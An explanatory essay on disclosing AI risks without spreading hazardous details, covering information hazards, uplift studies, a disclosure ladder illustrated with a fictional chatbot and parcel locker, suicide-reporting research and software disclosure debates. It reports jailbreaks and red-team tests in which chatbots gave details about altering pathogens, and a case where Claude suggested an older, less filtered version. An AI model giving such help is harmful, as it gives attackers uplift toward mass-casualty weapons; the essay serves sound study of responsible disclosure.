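# Warning the public about AI dangers without spreading hazardous details

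## What makes a warning about AI dangerous in itself?

People who test AI systems sometimes find that a system will help make a weapon, or that users can bypass the safeguards meant to prevent this. A public warning about such a finding can push the developer to fix the system and lawmakers to act. But would-be attackers may also learn from it that an attack is possible, which tool to use, or even how to carry it out. Researchers, companies and journals have therefore developed ways to warn people without revealing everything. They publish findings with details removed (redacted publication), share the withheld material only with applicants whose identity and purpose they have checked (controlled access), tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell anyone else (coordinated disclosure), or brief officials in private.

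The experience of David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, illustrates most of the difficulty of warning the public safely. In the summer of 2025, an AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the chatbot explained how to alter a dangerous pathogen and use it against the public, and added points he had not thought to ask about. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but Relman thought them insufficient. He asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen's name and other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company.

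Leaving out the pathogen protects the public. The chatbot is unnamed because of a contract, and it is less clear that this protects anybody, since customers and officials cannot tell which product had the problem. For the same article, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared conversations with three chatbots that the newspaper named, but withheld others as too dangerous to share. He and other scientists worried that news coverage could guide bad actors, but hoped that scrutiny would make the companies improve their products.

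### Information hazards

The term for this worry, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Such information may still be worth publishing, since its benefits may well outweigh the risk.

Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. Four of these forms matter for warnings about AI, and a locked biscuit cupboard in a house with children can illustrate them all.

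A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the combination of a padlock on a household cupboard. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that can be dangerous without such detail. For example, a child who has a screwdriver and hears that the cupboard door would come off at the hinges can work out the rest. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make someone else more likely to try to repeat it and to succeed.

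An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to a potent idea or fact, even if it is already public. For example, a parent who forbids children to touch a cupboard they have ignored for years draws their attention to it. A *template hazard* arises when someone provides an example that others can imitate. A child who watches an older sibling get into the cupboard learns how to do it, including details that nobody would have thought to describe.

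Repeating a fact in a warning can be unsafe even if the fact is already public, because it can create an attention hazard. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary faces a long search for a good one, and public discussion of what most worries experts will shorten that search. Attention hazards are the easiest of these dangers to dismiss, because "it is already on the internet" sounds like a complete answer. Google made a similar argument about Esvelt's conversations with its chatbot Gemini, saying its biologists had judged the information publicly available and not harmful. Bostrom's argument doesn't show that Google was wrong about those particular conversations.

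A chatbot transcript printed in full could contain all four forms. An editor can remove the data by blanking out the names and quantities, but the transcript still gives readers a template for leading a chatbot through the subject.

Withholding details can also cause harm. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices concealment may infer that the hidden thing is valuable, and that clumsy suppression often backfires. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also thinks that in many cases "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information so often outweigh its harms and because restrictions on information have historically served special interests. He adds that an information hazard is itself perhaps the strongest reason for uncompromising openness, since people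 who grant themselves convenient exceptions may wear away the habit of truthful reporting. Anyone who withholds a detail to protect the public relies on that habit, because the public has to take their word for the rest.

### What the AI system adds

A warning about an AI system can reveal little hazardous information if the system adds little to what a person could do without it. *Uplift* is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with a baseline such as internet search. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors, describes how researchers measure it. One group of people attempts a task with the AI system, another attempts it without, and the researchers compare the results. Laws and treaties restrict experiments in which volunteers try to make a weapon, so researchers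 usually set a *proxy task*, a harmless procedure that requires similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues called the evidence mixed. Earlier studies, which had few participants and used models that soon went out of date, found little or no effect. A more recent study found that systems without safeguards gave substantial help with proxy tasks. Bengio and colleagues also report that some evaluators withhold their results entirely because the results are sensitive. Fear of information hazards therefore leaves less public evidence for judging how large those hazards are.

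Much of this knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic, an AI developer, faced this problem in 2026 with several scientists who had used its models for work that could have served either vaccine development or weapons. Anthropic could not tell which they intended, but it banned their accounts because missing a real plot could have severe consequences. When it disclosed the cases in September, it withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, partly because it was still unsure of their aims. Publishing those details could have harmed innocent people, as well as helping anyone who did intend to build weapons.

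A *jailbreak* is an input or technique that makes a model give help that its safeguards should block. The New York Times tried a standard one on OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which then discussed details of a lethal virus. A *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of harmful requests, so a published description of one could help people with different aims. But a jailbreak is a flaw in a product, and a developer who learns of it can try to fix it.

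This remedy is mostly unavailable for an *open-weight model*. Anyone can download the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and the developer can neither recall nor patch the copies. Users can also remove its safeguards. The problem is considerable among specialised biological tools. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Webster and colleagues, who rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, with 61.5% of those fully open source. They also cite a survey that found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 such tools. Anyone who names one of these tools in a warning shows attackers where to look, and the developer may have no way to fix it.

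### A ladder of detail

A finding can be published at many levels of detail, so a choice between publishing and withholding it is too coarse. Five levels, from least to most detailed, are enough for most purposes: that a danger exists, the class of system and of harm, the specific model or target, the method, and working instructions.

In this example, a tester discovers that a fictional chatbot, Tansy, will help a thief open a fictional brand of parcel locker, Pellbox. The table gives the finding at each rung and shows what four kinds of reader gain from it beyond the rung above.

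| Rung and wording | Citizen | Official | Defender (the makers of Tansy and Pellbox) | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "AI systems can help thieves." | A general reason for concern | A reason to ask questions | Nothing to act on | Very little |
| 2. "Chatbots can help people break into parcel lockers." | Can collect parcels sooner | Knows which industries to call in | Can start checking its own product | The idea, and a much shorter search |
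| 3. "Tansy can help people break into Pellbox lockers." | Can avoid both products | Knows which two firms to question | Knows that the problem is its own | A place to start; the rest is trial and error |
| 4. "Pellbox lockers accept expired courier codes, and Tansy's filter does not recognise questions about them as help with theft." | Almost nothing | Can judge whether a proposed fix makes sense | Knows what to repair | A method that a capable person can complete |
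| 5. The exact messages to type into Tansy, and the keys to press on the locker | Nothing | Proof, if somebody can test it | Can reproduce the break-in and check that the repair holds | Everything; skill no longer matters |

A citizen gets nearly all the practical benefit by the third rung, while an attacker gains most from the fourth and fifth. Defenders need those last two rungs as well, but they are few and can be contacted directly, so the tester can share those rungs with them privately. The public warning can therefore stop at the third rung. The drawback is that the earlier rungs offer the least proof, and a citizen who reads the second sentence in the table cannot check it.

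Real warnings do not always fit on a single rung. Relman's warning is on the second rung with regard to the chatbot. In its account of the blocked scientists, Anthropic named its own model but said much less about the people and agents involved.

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts information about biological safety tests into three tiers. The research question, general field and main findings are public, fully specified threat models and in-depth methods are shared with trusted networks, and specific model vulnerabilities are private. The document recommends naming the tested model if the public can already use it, so that outside experts can help with a fix. It also recommends that nobody publish the model's name if the results show an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly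 increase biological risk. These recommendations conflict when a publicly available model has such a vulnerability.

Whether several items belong in the public report also depends on the test result. Developers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private once a model has crossed a danger threshold, whereas some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability. Both practices are sensible, but if a developer follows them consistently, an unusually thin report will suggest a bad result, which is Bostrom's point about concealment.

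*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a different kind of ladder, based on audience and timing. Its four levels of disclosure are public, public with redactions, controlled access for vetted third parties, and delayed release, in which researchers announce at once that a finding exists and why it is restricted, then release the material later. The two ladders serve different purposes and work best together. The tester could publish the second sentence about the lockers today, send the fifth rung to the two manufacturers, and release the fourth after the repair.

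### A simple frame for the harm

A rough formula helps to keep apart the ways in which a warning can do damage and good. It is only an illustration, made up for the purpose and not taken from any published model:

**Expected harm = N × p × (1 − d) × H**

*N* is the number of attempts in some period, say a year. *p* is the chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody stopped it, *d* is the share of those otherwise successful attempts that defences stop, and *H* is the damage that one success does. So N × p attempts would succeed without defences, a fraction 1 − d of those succeed despite them, and the total damage is N × p × (1 − d) × H.

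News that chatbots can help with parcel lockers may tempt people who had never considered it, which raises N, although how often warnings do this is an empirical question. The method and the instructions raise p. The response to the warning, such as a patched filter or a new lock, raises d. The warning also raises H if it steers attackers from minor harms to serious ones, and may lower H if it leads people to prepare. Because the factors multiply, a warning that leaves H unchanged reduces expected harm only if it shrinks 1 − d by a larger factor than it increases N × p.

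The formula above describes how much a warning adds to a risk. Researchers have built much fuller models from similar parts to estimate how much AI adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how much evidence such as benchmark scores should shift each factor, and a computer draws many random samples from their estimates to produce a range for the total risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports tentative results for nine cyberattack scenarios, using four factors: the number of actors, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. These results are based on expert judgement rather than counts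 of actual attacks, but they suggest that it would be a mistake to consider only p, the factor that redaction mainly limits.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calculates yearly risk from the expected number of attempts and the chance of success given the time people invest. It defines uplift as the difference in risk with and without the AI assistant. It assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, which is a reasonable simplification for a product's safeguards. Applied to a public warning, that assumption would rule out the attention hazard, which is largely a change in the number of attempts.

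The simple formula treats the factors as independent, but they aren't. People who try something because they saw it in the news are probably less competent on average than those who were already planning it, so N may go up while the average p goes down. The formula also ignores timing. Attackers can use a published method the same day, but d rises only once somebody has built and installed a defence.

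Even then, the defence may not cover everything attackers can reach. Esvelt told The New York Times that Anthropic had changed the filters on its chatbot Claude so that it would refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When the newspaper asked about the same microbe, Claude refused and suggested switching to a previous version, which went into detail. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company had arranged this on purpose because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

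## Can saying that a misuse is possible encourage people to try it?

A warning can raise the number of attempts, the N in the formula above, even if it contains no new facts. Suppose a newspaper reports that the police are worried about thieves using chatbots to open parcel lockers, and that all of this has been on the internet for months. A reader who had never thought about lockers now has a goal. He may also conclude that it is achievable, since the police probably wouldn't worry about something impossible. He also learns what the police fear, which is more useful to a terrorist than to a thief, because terrorists want to frighten people. And, as Bostrom argued, the experts' worry shortens his search for a good idea.

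The shorter search can also raise p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, because the attacker wastes less time on bad ideas. Even if officials are wrong when they announce that an attack is easy, more people may try it, though most of them will fail.

### Al-Zawahiri's message

The main historical evidence for attention hazards is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote on 15 April 1999. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) gives it as the first example of how information about biological risks can do harm.

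The message became public because Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought two used computers in Kabul after the Taliban lost the city in November 2001. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) reports that the seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. ArtsJournal (2004), summarising Cullison's account, reported that al-Zawahiri had been the main user of the desktop computer, which held nearly a thousand documents. A looter's claim is weak evidence of where the computers came from, but Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* reported at the time that, according to the Journal, US officials had confirmed the files were authentic.

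Al-Zawahiri wrote to Atef about a book he had been reading on chemical and biological weapons, remarking that despite the extreme danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to produce from easily available materials. He then listed what made them attractive, passed on further reading he had found through the book, and recommended finding a specialist. Pita and Gunaratna date the start of the group's programme to the following month.

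Al-Zawahiri himself reported that his enemies' worries had given him the idea and made it seem feasible. His account is a very direct example of the problem, but there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

Al-Qaeda had wanted weapons of mass destruction for years. Pita and Gunaratna note that the structure it adopted in the early 1990s included a committee for such weapons, and that bin Laden declared acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, adds that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought al-Qaeda's interest followed the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. If Tenet was right, a real attack prompted that interest, and the attack would have been in the news whatever officials said about it.

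These facts suggest that the warnings redirected an existing ambition rather than created it. They don't quite contradict al-Zawahiri, since a group can want terrible weapons in general and settle on germs because it keeps hearing about them.

Nobody knows which warnings al-Zawahiri had in mind. Pita and Gunaratna mention William Cohen, then US defence secretary, as a possible source. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its population. Someone allegedly found a photograph of the scene in Afghanistan, which suggests a link but doesn't prove one. Al-Zawahiri was also trying to interest a colleague in a project, and people doing that tend to write things like "we have been slow to notice this", so his remark may not be a reliable account of what prompted his interest.

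The group had heard that the weapons were simple to make, and it gave the programme a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first microbiologist failed to obtain what he needed and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Accounts differ on how far his successor got. Harmouch writes that the two men obtained anthrax strains and that only the American invasion stopped them. Pita and Gunaratna treat this only as a possibility and stress how difficult the remaining steps are, even for military programmes. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money, but it sprayed a harmless vaccine strain from a Tokyo rooftop. In the formula, the talk of simplicity may have raised N while p stayed low.

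### What researchers have measured about suicide reporting

One message can't show how often publicity has this effect or how large the effect is. Researchers have measured both for suicide, which people sometimes imitate after seeing it in the news. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled 31 studies that compared the number of suicides before and after news coverage, and based its main results on the 20 with the lower risk of bias.

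After the media reported that a celebrity had died by suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When the reports gave the celebrity's method, deaths by the same method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). Most of the studies behind these estimates tracked suicides for about a month. For coverage of suicide in general, suicides rose by 0.2% per additional article, with an interval from a slight fall to a slight rise, so the researchers found no association.

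The 13% is the rise in all suicides, and the 30% is the rise in suicides by one method. Neither figure compares articles that named a method with articles that didn't, so the difference between them doesn't show how much harm naming the method adds. Some of the 30% rise may come from people who would otherwise have died by another method. Switching methods can't explain the rise in the total, however, so Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues think that coverage may both increase suicidal thoughts and influence how people act on them.

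The estimates have other weaknesses. The studies are observational, so they can't prove that the coverage caused the deaths, and their results varied widely. There are signs that some studies that found no effect went unpublished, in which case 13% is too high. Three of the 14 studies behind that figure concerned the same actor, and keeping only the best of the three lowers it to 10%. The reassuring result for general coverage comes from five studies, which typically followed up for only one day and combined stories that may do harm with stories that may help.

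The pooled figures also leave out the case most like a warning about a new technology, because Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded studies of methods that were still rare and only beginning to spread. *The Impact of Media Reporting* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2013) examined one such method in Taiwan, where a significant rise in its use appeared to follow an increase in newspaper reports about it. No celebrity or other key death explained the spread, and the newspapers never put these deaths on their front pages. But in 1994 the Taiwanese media had covered two deaths by the same method for about a week, and its use didn't spread. *Media effects on suicide methods* (Cheng, Chen and Yip, 2017) summarises earlier research as showing that reports of a new method seem to increase its use, but reports of a familiar one do so only when a celebrity has used it. If that pattern holds for other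 kinds of harm, publicity is most dangerous when it introduces an option that few people had considered.

Media stories about someone who came through a crisis may reduce suicides. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who prepares to kill himself but lets others talk him out of it. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers and concluded that the media can be both a risk factor and a protective factor. When Sisask and Värnik (2012) reviewed the field in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, the protective effects had received less research than the harmful ones.

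The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention have turned these findings into guidelines, which ask journalists to leave out the method and the place, avoid sensational headlines, take particular care with celebrities, report how people cope, and say where readers can find help. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies of the effects of such guidelines in different countries. The share of news items that left out the method rose by about a third. Only three studies counted deaths, and their pooled result, a 3% fall, was compatible with anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Journalists do change how they write when asked, but it is not yet clear how many lives this saves. The largest fall in deaths was in Austria, where the effect was clearest in regions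 where journalists worked closely with the guidelines' developers.

### How much carries over to rare attacks

Suicidal thoughts are common enough that every newspaper has many vulnerable readers. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a survey in which 4% of American adults had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. Very few readers want to kill strangers with a pathogen, and those who do need skills, equipment and a long time, so they would make little progress on an impulse that fades within a month. Identifying with a beloved actor who died by suicide also has no obvious counterpart here, although identifying with an admired attacker might come close.

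Such attacks are also too rare for a similar study. Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, writing in CTC Sentinel's *The Biological Threat* (2022), found that only 38 of more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019 involved biological weapons, or less than one a year. If publicity raised that number by 13%, as it seems to do for suicides, there would be about one extra attack per decade, which statisticians could not distinguish from chance. Failing to detect an attention effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Because one successful attack could do enormous damage, even an effect too small to detect could be worth avoiding.

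The closest thing to a natural experiment is the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave biological threats nearly as much publicity as possible. Ackerman and his co-authors judged that it "probably has not moved the needle much" on bioterrorism. They thought it might encourage apocalyptic cults and some extremists but would discourage most other groups, which could see that a contagious disease might also strike their own supporters. Harmouch is more worried, and quotes al-Qaeda's remarks on how an invisible enemy had pinned down armies and ruined economies. Both views are expert judgements, and they concern a natural disease, which showed the damage a pathogen can do without suggesting that an amateur could make one.

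For jailbreaks, the comparison with suicide reporting may be closer. Trying to get a chatbot to misbehave takes minutes, needs no equipment and appeals to many people who mean no harm. A news story that a particular chatbot is easy to fool could plausibly produce a burst of attempts the same evening. The developer could count those attempts, which nobody can do with secret weapons programmes. Most would come from idle curiosity, but they could still uncover a method that someone else puts to worse use.

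### Does one more mention matter?

People who favour speaking openly can reply that one more article about the best-known dangers makes no difference. Bakerlee and Alexanian largely accept this in their guidance for people taking a course on pandemics. They consider it generally safe to discuss what is already well known, and reserve the term "attention hazard" for cases such as drawing attention to information that is public but obscure. Their list of safe topics includes what language models can currently tell people about classic biological weapons, but they warn that information about models' ability to come up with ideas for new ones could be hazardous.

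They also use a made-up calculation to show why obscurity matters. In it, a weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years and will become widely known in ten years anyway. Revealing it today exposes the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, which is 50% longer. They conclude that this adds 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. Strictly, a 50% increase in 5% of the risk raises the total by 2.5% of its original size, which is less than 2.5 percentage points unless catastrophe was already certain.

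The same arithmetic supports the reply about famous dangers. If everyone would have heard of the design within a year, revealing it today lengthens the exposure from 29 years to 30, or by about 3%. If everyone has already heard of it, revealing it adds nothing. The weak point is that this treats a danger as either known or unknown. Al-Zawahiri could have read about germ warfare in any good library before 1999, but by his own account he took notice only because his enemies repeatedly mentioned it.

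Silence can also leave defenders unprepared. Harmouch notes that the 9/11 Commission blamed the 2001 attacks partly on a failure of imagination, and argues that policymakers should now be imagining much worse. Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme gives her argument some support. Pita and Gunaratna report that an official American commission concluded in 2005, based on documents from Afghanistan, that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies had estimated. A government is unlikely to look for a danger it has never heard of, although public discussion would not have told the agencies what was going on in a laboratory near Kandahar.

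Bakerlee and Alexanian answer that defenders can often prepare without the specifics. Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and vaccines that manufacturers can quickly adapt would help against many pathogens, so hearing about one more may not change anybody's plans. They add that a weakness in biological defences is usually much harder to repair than a software bug. This is a good argument for keeping quiet about a particular pathogen, but a poor one for keeping quiet about the danger in general, because governments have to be worried before they will pay for clean air and vaccines. It is even weaker for a flaw in a chatbot's safeguards, since the developer has to know about the flaw to fix it.

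### A paper that calls itself an attention hazard

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that language models substantially improved novices' performance on biology tasks. In the paper's impact statement, a short section on the consequences of the research, they acknowledge that the work documents a potential "barrier-lowering" attention hazard. Would-be attackers can learn from the finding that they may need less expertise than they thought.

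They argue that publishing is still justified because concealing the evidence would hide a rapidly changing risk and delay better governance, training and access controls. They also point out that they left out all operational detail and reported only aggregated results, and that early evidence lets biosecurity experts design safeguards before these abilities are widespread.

Leaving out the details is sensible and addresses other hazards, but an attention hazard needs no details, as the al-Zawahiri message illustrates. The case for publishing therefore depends on whether the benefits outweigh the encouragement, and Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how many people their finding might encourage. They were probably right to publish. The claim that chatbots could help amateurs with biology was already familiar by 2026, so the paper did more to supply evidence, which governments lack, than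 to draw attention to the idea.

The wording is easier to criticise. The abstract ends by stating that language models substantially help novices with "biological tasks previously reserved for trained practitioners". But the study covered only work on a computer, and the researchers describe the effect on laboratory work as an urgent open question. A biologist will gather this from "in silico" in the title, but a journalist in a hurry may miss it and report that anyone can now do what virologists do, which is uncomfortably close to what al-Zawahiri said he had been hearing. Stating plainly in the abstract that the study did not test laboratory work would have made the paper more accurate and less encouraging to people considering misuse.

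### Choosing the words

Much of the remedy is in the wording. The table gives examples for the fictional parcel lockers, with everything in the right-hand column taken as true.

| Likely to encourage thieves | Still a warning |
|---|---|
| "Anyone can now break into a parcel locker." | "Chatbots can explain some of the steps, but most people who tried would still fail." |
| "The delivery companies have no answer." | "Two manufacturers are changing their locks, and every locker has a camera." |
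| "The five easiest lockers to rob" | "Some lockers are much weaker than others, and we have told the makers which." |
| "This is what keeps police chiefs awake at night." | "Police chiefs want a law that makes manufacturers test their locks." |
| "A gang could empty a whole city's lockers by Christmas." | "Thieves have tried this before, and the police caught most of them." |

The third row matters most for AI. Bakerlee and Alexanian consider it safe to mention that some companies selling synthetic DNA don't screen their orders properly, but hazardous to list those companies. Similarly, a tester can say that safeguards vary between chatbots without ranking them by strength, although customers and officials would find such a ranking useful. Bakerlee and Alexanian also recommend taking examples from well-documented history, which gives attackers no new ideas. Examples from the history of bioterrorism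 have the further advantage that many of the attempts were expensive failures.

These warnings should not give false reassurance. If an AI system has made a difficult step easy, a tester who stresses the difficulty of the whole attack should say which kinds of work remain hard, and shouldn't claim that defences exist when they don't. A careful warning is also less likely to make the evening news. Cohen's bag of sugar was memorable because he left out everything that makes anthrax hard to use, and fewer viewers would have been alarmed if he had included it.

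## When does publishing the details help defenders more than attackers?

Careful wording limits how many people a warning encourages, but whoever found the danger still has to decide what to do with the method and the instructions, the fourth and fifth rungs of the ladder. People who look for flaws in software have argued for decades about whether publishing every detail makes the public safer or helps criminals. Each side is right about some flaws, depending largely on how quickly somebody can fix them.

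### The case for full disclosure

*Full disclosure* means making every detail of a security flaw public. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, argues that secrecy depends on two false assumptions: that attackers can't find flaws by themselves, and that companies will pay to fix flaws nobody has heard of. A flaw hurts a company's customers much more than it hurts the company, so the company treats it as a public relations problem. Publishing the details makes that problem worse, so the company fixes the flaw.

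By Schneier's account, researchers first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Then researchers announced that a flaw existed without giving details, and companies called it "theoretical". Companies started fixing flaws only once researchers published the details. This history is a serious objection to the compromise suggested for the parcel lockers. Schneier accepts that researchers should give a company a head start, but he thinks this works only because the company knows that publication will follow. He also argues that people need the information to judge their own risks, as customers and as voters.

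*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) summarises a related argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire about why open-source software can be safe even though anyone can read its code. Software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and programmers improve the code when they learn of them. An army gains much less from publishing a map of its minefields, because outsiders have little to teach it.

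Scientists applied similar reasoning to AI in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that malicious people could easily build one and that defenders needed one to study. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. He later defended releasing his own team's model by arguing that the danger was real and researchers therefore needed access.

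Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, point out that attackers have a strong incentive to work out an exploit, while defenders are busy with other things. Published details therefore save defenders work that attackers would have done anyway. Lent and colleagues also discuss a hypothetical medical implant that has a security flaw and whose manufacturer has gone out of business. There is no manufacturer to tell privately, and the patients may want to know about the flaw.

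### The case for withholding

In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, Schneier (2001) replied to Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre. Culp had called publishing flaws "information anarchy" and claimed that everyone would be much safer if researchers kept the details to themselves. It was easy to suspect him of self-interest, since Microsoft had to pay for the patches and endure the bad press. His argument for secrecy is much stronger when nobody can produce a patch.

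Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who in 2003 published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. He wrote that the only simple and completely effective remedy was to replace the system with one that had no master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He came from computer security, where publishing weaknesses was normal, but a hotel's door locks can't be fixed with a software update.

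Some knowledge enables attacks against which there is hardly any defence. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that if scientists had published how to enrich uranium in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but not to protect their own.

### Who gains from a publication?

To tell these cases apart, Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a publication can fail their test and still be worthwhile.

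Attackers gain little from published information that they would have discovered themselves or heard from one another. Researchers often add that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe don't count this as a reason to publish. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a good rule for a profession, since otherwise everyone can publish on the grounds that everyone else will. But it may overstate the harm a single tester does by publishing, because if a rival's paper is coming out next week, keeping quiet delays attackers by only a week.

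Independent discovery now seems to be common, at least in software. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A staff member told him that once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days. Anand asks how many other people found it and said nothing. Repeated reports like these make it hard for someone who finds a flaw to assume that nobody else knows about it, though they don't prove that any criminal found this one.

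To use published details, attackers also have to come across them, understand them and have whatever else the attack requires. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the information but not to discover it. A published trick for opening Pellbox lockers helps an amateur burglar a great deal, but it doesn't help a master locksmith, who could have found it himself, or a toddler, who couldn't use it. The form of the publication matters too, since a scientific insight mainly helps people who are already skilled, while ready-made code helps people who aren't.

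Since 2020, chatbots have probably changed who benefits from the details in a paper. They can explain a difficult paper and write the code, so less skilled people can use it. They can also find flaws, so more people don't need the paper.

Shevlane and Dafoe again start by asking whether defenders would have found out anyway. A warning is valuable if a technology can be misused in many hidden ways, but redundant if there is only one obvious way. But the same warning shortens an attacker's search, as Bostrom cautioned, so this factor favours publication less than it first appears.

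Whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers also depends on how many more people will work on a solution, and whether one exists. Publicity can bring in many programmers, but some weaknesses are part of a system's basic design and some attacks overwhelm any defence. Scientists have been looking for an HIV vaccine for decades without finding one, despite plenty of publicity.

Finally, the fix has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can change the site for every visitor at once, and downloaded software often updates itself, but someone has to fix each door lock by hand.

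### Why the habits of software security may not suit AI

Nearly all of these factors favour publishing flaws in software. The flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find them anyway. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and spreads easily. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed conclusions about openness from this unusually favourable case. The people who published rivals to GPT-2 borrowed from software security, and so did OpenAI when it called its delayed release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure".

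AI systems often imitate people, so the weakness an attacker exploits may be an ordinary human habit. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used a fake voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. Nobody can patch the habit of recognising people by their voices, and it would be hard to persuade everyone to give it up. Software that detects fakes may help, but an attacker who has the detector can use it to discard the fakes it catches. When Grover's creators filtered its articles in this way, the detector was worse at spotting the remaining ones until they retrained it. Checking every phone call for fake voices would also mean listening to all of them.

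Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing risky AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their examples are mostly tools that anyone could misuse, whereas a jailbreak is a defect in a product, and is comparable to a software flaw if one company runs that product. The factors they consider can therefore favour disclosing how someone got past a chatbot's safeguards, at least once the company has fixed the flaw, but still count against disclosing the information about a virus that the chatbot then produced.

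### Attacks before and after disclosure

Schneier and Culp disagreed partly about facts, which Bilge and Dumitras (2013) tried to measure in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*. They used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. For flaws that had since become public, they checked whether malicious files exploiting them had first appeared before the disclosure.

A study of 11 million computers found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously known were exploited this early. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, and in one case for 30 months. This supports Schneier's claim that attackers find flaws on their own. However, 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure spread knowledge of the flaws beyond a few skilled attackers,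 the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000, which is what Culp was worried about.

The 100,000 figure is a maximum, and it counts different malicious files rather than victims. Criminals often repackage the same attack in a new file, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains the whole increase. Disclosure also leads to patches and better virus detection, so many of the later attacks may have failed. In the formula's terms, they measured something close to N and did not measure d. They say that settling the argument would require data on how quickly people install patches.

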